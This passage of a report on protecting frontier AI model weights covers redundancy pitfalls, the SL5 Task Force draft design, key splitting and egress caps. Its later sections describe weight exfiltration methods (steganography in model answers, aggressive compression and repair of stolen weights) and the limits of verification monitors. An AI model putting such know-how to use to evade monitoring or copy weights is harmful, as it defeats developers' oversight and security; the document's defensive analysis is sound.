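One of Sagan's reasons is that extra components can introduce hidden common causes of failure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his aircraft illustration. A spare engine can keep a plane in the air when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures disable all the other engines. If each engine failed on 1 per cent of flights (far too often for a real engine, but convenient for arithmetic),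 a plane with one engine would crash on 1 per cent of flights, a plane with two on 0.8 per cent and a plane with three on 1.2 per cent. An extra guard can likewise defeat the other guards if he is a traitor.

Sagan also warned that people, unlike engines, may shirk responsibility, working less carefully if they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* gives an example from transport. In August 2007, a crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing they were conventional. Nobody had checked the missiles because everyone assumed that someone else would. The plane spent more than 24 hours on runways without the special guards that nuclear weapons normally have.

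Finally, he worried that people who feel safer take greater risks. In 1986, managers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters objected to launching in unusually cold weather, but they dropped their objections after an official reminded them that a booster joint had a second rubber seal. The same cold stiffened both seals, and the shuttle exploded. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to launch instead to a culture in which people had gradually come to treat the risk as normal.

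Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's alarming results depended on assumed numbers and showed only that the number of guards needs careful thought. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force's effectiveness peaks at about 84 per cent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. Nobody had public data to show which model was closer to the truth, so Bunn recommended collecting some from exercises with mock attackers.

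Bunn added that a larger force has enough people to require two of them for any critical task, and that one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five. His argument is persuasive for a gunfight, but weights or chips may be stolen without one, since a single guard can quietly open a door. Bunn and Sagan later wrote the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

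Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three mechanisms. Only common causes, modeled as infiltrators among the guards, reduced security on their own. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse, while greater risk-taking left the system closer to failure. The best remedy in the simulation was to increase supervision of the guards as their number grew.

The simulation tests whether Sagan's argument is coherent, not whether it is true, and its finding that shirking does limited harm depends partly on how many guards are hired. In Ghaffarzadegan's figures, when a force is 20 per cent larger than necessary, each guard is only 70 per cent effective, so the force is 16 per cent weaker overall. Doubling the force more than makes up for the loss. A company that adds just one more reviewer to a process might stop where the loss is greatest.

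For model weights, shirking is an obvious danger to dual authorization, which requires two approved people to both consent to an action. If each signs because they assume the other has read the request, the company has at most one layer of protection. The company could also take greater risks, such as sending encrypted weights to more sites because the encryption seems strong.

### Shared causes in weight and chip security

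Some shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because the layers they connect appear in different parts of a security plan. Those listed below are worth checking for on any route.

| Shared cause | What can fail together | Loss at risk | What could separate the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator | Access rules, egress limit and the logs that would reveal a change to either | Copied weights | Different people in charge of each, with no one able to override the rest |
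| One key service | Encryption of stored copies, of drives in transit and of weights sent to customers | Copied weights | Separate services, or keys that need two organisations to release them |
| One chip vendor | Memory isolation, root of trust and attestation | Copied weights, tampered hardware | Protections that do not rely on the chip, such as a guarded building |
| One freight company | Seals, tracking and the chain of custody | Tampered hardware, stolen or diverted chips | Seals and counts that somebody outside the company checks |
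| One firmware signer | The start-up check on every device that trusts the signer's key | Tampered hardware, then copied weights | A second signature from a different organisation |

The chip vendor may be the hardest of these to avoid. A developer can hire a second administrator much more easily than it can replace the accelerators its software is written for. Several security features from one vendor give less protection than you would expect from their number, especially if many of the vendor's chips share attestation keys. For example, a government that passed its messages through two of Crypto AG's weakened cipher machines would probably have had little more secrecy than with one.

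A second supplier adds a layer of protection only if a thief has to get past both suppliers. If a developer splits a shipment of accelerators between two freight companies, a thief can target either one, and staff at either company can betray the crates they carry. Splitting the shipment limits how many chips one theft can take, but it does not add a layer. If one company carries the crates and another inspects the seals and counts the chips on arrival, someone who wants to hide a theft or an opened crate has to corrupt both. This works only if the inspectors do their own count. If they copy the figures from the carrier's paperwork, the carrier's staff can hide missing chips by falsifying that paperwork.

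## How are weights protected in storage and while they move?

The SL5 draft of March 2026 is the most detailed public design for preventing a state from obtaining model weights. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. The design is deliberately incomplete. It covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce, and leaves most other controls to existing government standards.

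Thiergart and colleagues' draft is also still version 0.1. A copy hosted outside the Task Force's website is marked as updated on 4 June 2026, but it has the same version number and open questions as the March text.

### One isolated network inside another

A laboratory following the draft would develop, train and internally use its most valuable models on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to any outside network. The network can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, as long as encrypted links join them and every site meets the same rules.

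The air gap blocks the usual routes for an attacker abroad, such as logging in with a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in a public-facing server. But the laboratory still has to bring in data, software and machines, any of which can carry an attack, as the USB drive at Natanz did. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding outside data in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it and people have reviewed whatever the software flags. They concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries.

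The weights are stored in the weight enclaves, behind a second boundary. Besides the weights, each enclave holds only the systems for training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and research into the model's inner workings. An attacker who takes over a researcher's workstation in San Francisco could therefore send requests to the model but could not open the file that contains its weights. No network connects one enclave directly to another.

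If the attacker also gets into the enclave, the main remaining obstacle on the network is the egress limit, which is meant to work even when nobody has noticed the intrusion. Confining each enclave to one facility should also stop a break-in at one site from spreading to others. But if several enclaves hold the same weights, a thief needs to get into only the weakest. The Task Force has not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

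Machines inside an enclave run only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write programs on them interactively. This makes it harder for an intruder to run a tool for copying the weights, or for an employee to improvise one.

It does not stop harmful code that a reviewer has approved by mistake, or code signed with a stolen signing key. An attacker could also combine approved operations, each harmless alone, in a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, or having engineers merge many small operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of the blocks leaks anything. They do not yet know whether either would work for ordinary training and inference.

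### Custodians, walls and radio waves

The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels by what they can access. Two people must consent to any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian from the highest level. The laboratory would enforce this technically, for example by splitting a key between the two, so that one person's login is not enough.

Dual authorization protects against a lone insider or a thief with one person's credentials. It fails if the two approvers collude, though rotating the pairs makes collusion harder to arrange. If both approve a harmful transfer, only protections that do not depend on their approval can stop it, such as an egress limit that neither can change.

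The physical rules come mostly from US standards for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Every machine with network access to protected information must be in what the draft calls a Red Zone. The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and it has no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is inside, and a custodian must escort everyone below the highest level, including a vendor's repair technician.

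If an intruder gets in, guards have five minutes to respond to the alarm where sensitive material is left in the open, and 15 minutes where it is locked away. Five minutes is probably long enough to pull a drive out of a server. The walls therefore delay a theft and make it visible, but encryption is needed to keep the stolen data secret.

Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. To contain them, Thiergart and colleagues require any enclave that processes protected models to have shielding around the whole room and around each rack. They also want filtered power, because signals can escape along the power line.

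The rack specification calls for 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. If someone leaves a gap in the room's shielding, the racks should still block most of the signal. The Task Force is undecided whether racks need to meet the full specification.

Shielding probably matters more for keys than for weights. If a leak reveals 1,000 bits a second, a thief would need more than 250 years to collect a terabyte of weights, but only about a quarter of a second to collect a 256-bit key. The egress limit can't stop the theft of a key, because a key that small fits under any practical cap.

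### Two encryptors on one cable

Any cable that carries enclave traffic out of a Red Zone has to run through a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms. The usual American rule for secure rooms applies only to unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues extend it to encrypted traffic. A spy then has to get through the conduit unnoticed before recording any encrypted data.

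Conduit works for cables between neighbouring buildings. Nobody can guard every metre of a cable between San Francisco and a distant data centre, so long links depend much more on encryption.

For links between sites, the draft adopts the "Rule of Two" from a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that lets agencies protect classified information with commercial products. At each connection, data passes through at least two network encryptors made by different companies. An encryptor is a device that scrambles all data leaving a site and unscrambles all data arriving. The first encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result. If one encryptor is faulty or its encryption is broken, the other still protects the data from someone tapping the cable.

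Using encryption boxes from two manufacturers is forced diversity of the kind Littlewood and Strigini recommend. It guards against one manufacturer's mistakes in firmware, hardware design, key management or the handling of network protocols. But two brands can still share a weakness if both contain the same third-party component or rely on the same flawed mathematical method. An administrator who manages the keys of both is also a single point of failure for both. Neither box helps against an attacker inside one of the sites, because the data is unencrypted before the first box and after the last.

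Thiergart and colleagues require each encryptor to meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. The Task Force has not settled whether commercial encryptors are enough to protect against the most capable states.

A second encryptor also makes the link less reliable. If both encryptors are fail-closed, the link stops whenever either one breaks. Suppose each is out of service for 0.1 per cent of the time, or about 9 hours a year. Unless their failures overlap, the link is down for about 18 hours a year. A standby pair would reduce the outages but give attackers more equipment to target, and the draft leaves the backup arrangement open. An operator under pressure could restore service by bypassing the broken encryptor, but the other would then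 be the only one protecting the link.

### Splitting a key among five people

If one person holds the key to an encrypted checkpoint, that person can steal or lose it. Extra copies of the key protect against loss but give thieves more targets.

Thiergart and colleagues mention "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms" without saying how many people should share a key. A common method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets a company choose how many people hold shares of the key and how many of them are needed to rebuild it. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, five people each hold a share, and any three can rebuild the key.

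The method hides the key in a curve. Take a tiny key, the number 7, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The computer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and forms:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

The key is the curve's value at zero. The five shares are its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. The computer then erases the key and the two random numbers.

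Suppose the fourth and fifth people lose their shares. The other three can still rebuild the key, because three points fix a curve of this type:

key = 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7 (mod 17)

Suppose a thief steals the first two shares instead. The thief can work out that the key equals the third share minus 3, but the third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16. Each possibility gives a different key, so the thief knows no more about the key than before the theft. A faster computer would not help, because the two stolen shares contain no information about the third. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number of about 77 digits or more, and each share is then about as long as the key.

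The table compares this arrangement with simpler ones. For illustration, it assumes that a thief has a 10 per cent chance of copying what any one holder keeps, and that each holder separately has a 10 per cent chance of losing it.

| How the company keeps the key | Thief gets the key | Company loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds it | 10% | 10% |
| Five people each hold a full copy | 41% | 0.001% |
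| Five people hold shares, and all five must combine them | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five people hold shares, and any three can combine them | 0.86% | 0.86% |

Only the 3-of-5 arrangement keeps both risks below 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that the holders fail independently, which would be false if all five kept their shares in the same model of safe or reported to the same manager. The company should replace the shares after any loss, because a thief may have the missing one.

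Splitting a key does not protect it while a machine is using it, because the machine must first assemble the whole key. An attacker who controls the machine at that moment may not need any of the shares. Anthropic notes in a design paper on confidential inference that weights have the same problem.

### Sending a checkpoint by road

For transfers that exceed the egress limit, Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted media "with appropriate physical safeguards", but they do not list the safeguards or explain how to send the keys. The table shows a possible transfer of a 2 TB checkpoint to an enclave at another site and marks which parts come from the draft.

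| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval | Two people approve the transfer, at least one of them a custodian from the highest sensitivity level | Draft |
| 2. Encryption | The sending enclave encrypts the checkpoint onto two drives, each holding half and each with its own key | Encryption: draft. Two drives and two keys: illustration |
| 3. Labelling | The enclave signs the data, and staff record each drive's serial number and numbered seal | Illustration |
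| 4. Transport | Two couriers carry the drives in separate vehicles | Physical safeguards: draft. Couriers and vehicles: illustration |
| 5. Receipt | Two people at the other site check the serial numbers and seals and confirm what arrived | Two people present: draft. The checks: illustration |
| 6. Keys | Once the sender has the receipt, each key follows as five shares by three different routes | Illustration |
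| 7. Opening | Three custodians combine the shares in a hardware-protected key store, and the enclave decrypts the data and checks the signature | Key store: draft. The rest: illustration |
| 8. Clean-up | Staff destroy the shares and erase the drives | Illustration |

In step 6, the sender could put two shares on the encrypted network link, give two to one courier and give the last to another. An attacker who compromises a single route gets at most two shares, which reveal nothing. If one route fails, at least three shares still arrive, so the transfer can go ahead.

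If one drive never arrives, its key is still at the sending site, because the sender was waiting for the receipt before releasing it. The holders of the five key shares destroy them, and once three are gone, nobody can rebuild the key. A thief would then have a terabyte of encrypted data and no way to read it. The sender still has the original checkpoint and can send the missing half again under a new key.

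Losing the drive would be much worse if the keys had travelled first. A thief who already had three key shares could decrypt the data offline, and revoking the key would not prevent this because decryption does not require the company to confirm that the key is still valid. The order of the steps therefore matters more than how quickly the company reacts.

If a drive arrives late, someone might have copied or altered it on the way. If the encryption is sound, a copy is useless without the key, and the signature would expose any change to the weights. But the signature wouldn't expose a change to the drive's own firmware, which someone might have altered to attack the computer that reads it. The receiving site could open late drives only on an isolated machine, or reject them and ask for another copy.

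### What the laboratories have promised

Much less is public about how laboratories protect their weights today. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo compared two companies' commitments in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He pointed out that SL2 would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. He found that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete measure or benchmark, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

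Both companies may have changed their plans since. A commitment is also poor evidence of what a company does, because the company can do more or less than it promised.

The best public estimate of actual practice is an informal one from a conference talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart put most frontier laboratories somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3. She thought a few might be starting on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind, and said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, so she has a reason to stress the shortfall, but she also talks regularly to the people who run security at these companies. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights says only that most frontier developers "might already" follow the practices at its lower levels.

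None of this is verified practice, which would require an outsider to inspect the systems and publish the result. Anthropic's confidential-inference paper describes a possible design, so it does not show how the company protects Claude's weights today. The SL5 draft lists Anthropic's deputy head of security, OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind in its acknowledgments, but states that they do not necessarily endorse it. Their involvement suggests that the companies take the problem seriously, but does not commit any of them to building an enclave.

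Some promises will soon become legal duties. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* reports that from 1 January 2027 an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. At the federal level, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which is voluntary for private companies. The final version could be included in government contracts, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*.

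### Would laboratories accept the cost?

The most immediate objection to SL5 is that it would slow research. A researcher who wants to study a model's internals would have to write the code elsewhere, wait for it to be tested and signed, and then run it in an enclave where they couldn't edit it. If the code had a mistake, they might have to start over.

Thiergart and colleagues answer by applying the strictest rules only inside the enclaves. On the wider isolated network, researchers could still test code that humans have not fully reviewed, and models doing AI research could run experiments in confined environments. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart also rejected two practices of secret government programmes. She thought that dividing information into strict compartments would reduce productivity too much, and that frontier engineers would refuse to move to the desert to be near a data centre.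 The compromise seems sensible, but the draft gives no estimate of how much it would slow research.

More broadly, the Task Force says laboratories can prepare for SL5 without adopting it yet. The draft is meant to let them adopt it within six months of deciding to, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months. Preparing early makes sense because a company cannot build a shielded building or redesign a chip in six months.

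But waiting to switch it on is also risky, because a state already inside the ordinary network could copy the weights during those months, or before the company realises how valuable the model is. Nevo proposes pilot facilities that could also serve as emergency shelters for such models, which would shorten the dangerous period but not remove it.

A company may also be reluctant to adopt SL5 first. Nevo argues that a company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its systems, and that it falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. Having the option ready makes SL5 cheaper to adopt but does not change either incentive, which is one reason to involve governments. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security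 responsibility rather than a private business decision.

### Training in several buildings at once

Some developers may want to train one model across several data centres, because a single site may lack the electricity or space. The sites then have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections that each group of accelerators calculates for the weights. For a large model, one full set of gradients can be about as big as the weights, so it would exceed the egress limit and have to travel by courier.

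A courier delivering 2 TB once a day would match the average data rate of a good home internet connection, about 185 megabits a second, but the delay between deliveries would be a problem for training. In conventional training, the sites would exchange corrections after every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, a day contains 8,640 steps, so with a daily courier each site would work alone for 8,639 steps and then have to reconcile its version of the model with the others.

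Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make distributed training infeasible. In one example, which they call speculative, sites exchange gradients on physical media once a day during reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning may suit daily exchanges better than other training because much of its computing goes into attempting the tasks, but they present no experiment.

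The whole constraint depends on whether long-distance links can resist attack by a state. That question is still open, and the Task Force has asked for evidence on it. If such links proved safe, the Task Force could relax the constraint, but the egress limit would then have to let far more data through.

### Can a company vet its own staff and certify its own building?

Employees at every sensitivity level would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company would screen them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. At the top two levels, it would also interview employees and people who know them.

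But a company can use only sources lawfully open to private employers, so it cannot search an intelligence agency's files for a recruiter's name. Thiergart and colleagues say their scheme is the closest the private sector can get to government clearance, and that it may not be enough. They are also unsure how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they want.

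Handing vetting to the government would create other problems. Thiergart said official clearance is too slow for the AI industry, and laboratories depend on many foreign engineers they cannot replace. She wanted new forms of vetting that would let these engineers stay. Until those exist, dual authorization has to make up for some of what vetting misses. It can stop one recruited employee, but a state with two recruits in the right jobs could defeat it.

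Certification has a similar weakness. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a building meets the standard. The company loses money every month the building stands empty, which gives that person a strong reason to accept a cheaper substitute and still certify the building as SL5. The Task Force also lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside inspector with the power to refuse certification would be more convincing, but would need access to some of the most sensitive buildings in the industry.

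### Is any design proof against a state?

Some sceptics doubt that anyone can protect a constantly used file against a major power's top-priority operation for even two years. The Task Force claims only that its design could plausibly stop such an operation. Thiergart thinks no system can contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and values strong containment mainly because it would give people time to find something better.

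In 2025, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states. He expected full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. In 2026, RAND was more optimistic about its secure inference data centres. The two views are consistent because those data centres only run finished models, and a laboratory that trains new models and changes its code every day is much harder to secure.

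Timing may matter as much as feasibility. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, thinks that on the current path labs will probably reach SL5 only after AI systems can automate AI research. That would be too late for the kind of laboratory the draft is meant for.

Lower security levels can be reached sooner. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which RAND says a company can put in place step by step within six to 12 months. These controls address a danger that has already caused losses, since the known leaks of model weights came through trusted recipients. They would not keep out a determined state, and a laboratory that finishes them before starting on SL5 will lose up to a year that it needs for the buildings and chips SL5 requires.

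## Can a limit on outbound data stop theft after other defences fail?

If an attacker has broken into a weight enclave and can read the unencrypted weights without setting off an alarm, most of the protections described so far have failed on this route. The egress limit still slows the theft, because the file has to leave over a link that carries a limited amount of data per second. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce this "hard cap", so that an intruder who controls the servers cannot raise it.

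The time a theft takes is a division:

time = size of the weights ÷ (compression × cap × share of the cap the thief can use)

A thief using the whole link at 1 MB a second would need 11.6 days to send 1 TB, or about 28 hours after compressing the file tenfold. Somebody would probably notice if all legitimate traffic stopped for that long, so a careful thief would use only part of the link and take longer.

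A cap on the outbound data rate only delays a theft, but this is as good as prevention if the theft would take longer than the weights stay valuable. To keep a 1 TB model safe for two years from a thief who can compress it tenfold, the cap would have to be about 1.6 kB a second. At roughly 17 bits per token, that allows about 750 tokens a second across all users.

### From a blog post to a draft standard

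Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed the stricter measure of limiting the total amount of data that leaves the inference servers. If that total is smaller than the compressed weights, nobody can have taken the whole model over the network.

A limit on outbound data only works if a model's normal output is smaller than its weights. Greenblatt thought it might be, at least for a developer's best model. He reasoned that if that model generated vastly more text than its training data contained, the developer would do better to spend the money training a stronger one. He concluded that the number of tokens generated might be roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

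Greenblatt tested the idea on a hypothetical 100 TB model that writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in total. If the company could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights. But a small experiment published with the post compressed text only to somewhat below 1 bit per token, and Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights. For a model the size of Kimi K3, even the optimistic 10 TB would be about six times the size of the weights.

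Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave the proposal about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing attackers to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. He later added that the idea looked somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models. He thought this change mattered less than it might seem, because much of what those models generate is private reasoning that never has to leave the data centre.

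Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced egress controls, which limit outbound data, in May 2025 as part of the company's third tier of safeguards. Another Anthropic report describes that tier's security measures as protection against non-state attackers. The controls worked partly by detecting unusual bandwidth use, and could then block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which implies that they were not yet low enough. Anthropic also benefited from setting the limits because it had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

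The SL5 draft of 2026 goes further by requiring a cap that does not depend on detection. Thiergart and colleagues leave each laboratory to choose the figure based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. They suggest ways to work within a low cap, such as removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. A model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside to carry out.

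A low cap is more realistic for the enclave, whose users are the laboratory's own researchers and AI agents, than for a public service. Greenblatt cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generates about 100 billion words a day, which is about 7 MB a second at six bytes a word. A cap high enough to allow that much output would also let a thief who used the link's whole capacity send 1 TB in 40 hours.

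### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

On a public service, the thief does not need to take over the link. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an attacker who controls the inference server and also runs many fake customer accounts. The server hides pieces of the weights in the answers to those accounts, a technique called steganography. Their model of the theft has two formulas:

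days = (size × fraction left after compression) ÷ (data per user per day × fake users × share that is hidden data)

chance of success = (1 − p)^days

Here p is the chance that the defender notices on any one day. Brown and colleagues assume a 3.6 TB model, up to 200,000 fake users a day, up to a tenth of each answer as hidden data, and a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection. At the upper end of those assumptions, their formula gives these times:

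| What each user receives | Full file | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

For text alone, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. The type of output matters even more than compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that turn its output into pictures or speech. The company can then cap the text output tightly, because the larger picture and speech files don't count towards that cap.

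The detection rate is the model's weakest assumption. Brown and colleagues keep it fixed however fast the thief works, although a server leaking 3.6 TB in an afternoon should be easier to spot than one leaking it over 16 years. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the hacked servers, which somebody might notice.

### How small can the stolen file get?

Companies normally compress models so that they still run quickly, but a thief can accept a copy that works poorly at first and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this approach could make two Qwen models, which are tiny by frontier standards. They scored the repaired copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25 per cent.

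| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | Original score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

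The smaller model lost very little at 14-fold compression, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16-fold. Repairing it took a billion training tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the number used in its original training. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, but it got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the results are hard to compare. An existing compression method did about as well on the larger model at the two milder settings.

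In their abstract, Brown and colleagues claim compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", and they suggest in the paper that 160-fold may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. They base the 160-fold figure only on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and they lacked the resources to evaluate that model fully. Larger models do seem easier to compress on this measure, so the possibility is worth taking seriously, but planners should not treat 160-fold as a measured result.

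How much a thief can shrink a model file also depends on how compressed it already is. Kimi K3 stores most of its parameters in four bits, so reducing them to 1.15 bits each would shrink it only about 3.5-fold. Assuming tenfold compression therefore seems reasonable for a 16-bit file but probably too pessimistic for one the developer has already compressed.

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences:

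- They trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This raised the thief's cost by 3 to 10 per cent, which would turn a 28-hour theft into one of about 31 hours at most.
- They kept changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They then showed that an attacker could undo much of this. They recovered a single layer cheaply, though relearning the whole model at once looked much harder.
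- They hid a watermark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one accelerator, and it survived further training on 1.2 million tokens.

They prefer the watermark because it is cheap and fairly robust. It can help a company work out which server a stolen copy came from, but it does not stop the theft. They did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose, and their test was mild compared with their own attack, in which the thief throws away most of the detail in the weights and then trains the copy on a billion tokens.

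### Rerunning the answers to look for hidden data

A company can also make it harder to hide data in a model's answers. An early paper, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024), suggested having a language model flag text that looks improbable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a skilled attacker can hide data while keeping the text natural, and proposes checking whether the model would have given that answer.

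A language model picks each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. Given the same question, model and seed, an uncompromised server should therefore give almost the same answer. The server that passes messages to users logs all three along with the answer, and a separate verification server reruns a random sample of the logged requests. Rerunning a request takes less compute than answering it the first time, because the verifier can process a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

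The outputs of honest servers do not match perfectly, because accelerators can add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. Rinberg and colleagues sent one question to an OpenAI model 1,000 times with the same seed. Only one next token appeared at about 95 per cent of the points in the answers, and two appeared at nearly all the rest.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to use this leftover variation. If the verifier would accept any of the tokens in a set A at a given position, choosing among them can carry at most log₂|A| bits, where |A| is the number of tokens in the set. For a whole answer:

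hidden bits ≤ log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … + log₂|Aₙ|

A token position can carry hidden data only if the verifier would accept more than one token there. Two acceptable tokens allow one hidden bit, while without a verifier each position could carry about 16 bits. If a 500-token answer has two acceptable tokens at 2 per cent of its positions and one everywhere else, it can carry 10 hidden bits, compared with about 8,000 without a verifier.

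The paper's main theorem is a version of this limit. It holds for any hiding method, even if the thief receiving the data knows the seed. Rinberg and colleagues add two tighter theorems for a thief who does not know the seed. One gives a limit of about 0.02 bits per token using their own estimates. The other is supposed to be stricter, but its printed formula gives about 0.86 bits per token, so the formula probably contains a mistake.

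Tests of the verifier used four open models and 500 real user prompts. On the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5 per cent of the channel's capacity. This would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200, so one that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days. The real slowdown would be smaller for a thief who already had to keep the answers readable, because that thief was never using the full capacity.

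The paper's abstract gives the false alarm rate as 1 in 100 tokens, but its list of contributions gives it as 1 in 10,000. A typical 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at the first rate, while only about one in 20 such answers would contain any at the second.

Checking a small sample of messages can be enough to find hidden data. If 1 per cent of messages carry it, 460 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. But a single flagged message is weak evidence when harmless messages are also flagged, so the security team has to combine the evidence by user, machine or time period. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of grouping to the company because they do not know how an attacker would spread the leak.

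The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- The verification server and the logs are honest.
- The attacker cannot predict or influence which messages the verifier will check.
- The attacker cannot choose the seeds. (The paper is inconsistent here, since its threat model elsewhere lets outside attackers set them.)
- No data leaves by another route, such as the timing of replies.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because an attacker skilled enough to take over the inference servers may also be able to take over the verifier. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier on a separate system with its own team, possibly with almost no network connection. The verifier can run slowly, which makes it easier to protect than a server that has to respond quickly to customers.

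### Making honest answers smaller

A company can lower the cap on outbound data without turning legitimate users away if it compresses the answers it sends them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), which Rinberg traces back to Greenblatt's post, measures how far those answers can be compressed.

Their methods need a copy of the same small language model on each side of the capped connection. The small model predicts the next token, and the protected side sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. The better the small model predicts, the less data has to be sent. Since one copy has to sit outside the protected side, the company would choose a small model whose theft would matter much less than theft of the frontier model.

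The table applies their results to the earlier 1.6 kB cap, for 700-token answers. The last column is only a rough comparison, because they measured the methods on different kinds of text and the calculation ignores addresses and other overhead.

| Method | Size compared with the original | Does the user get the model's exact words? | Answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | Yes | 1 |
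| Prediction by a small model trained on the topic | About 10% | Yes | 11 |
| A short rewrite, then prediction | About 3.4% | No | 32 |
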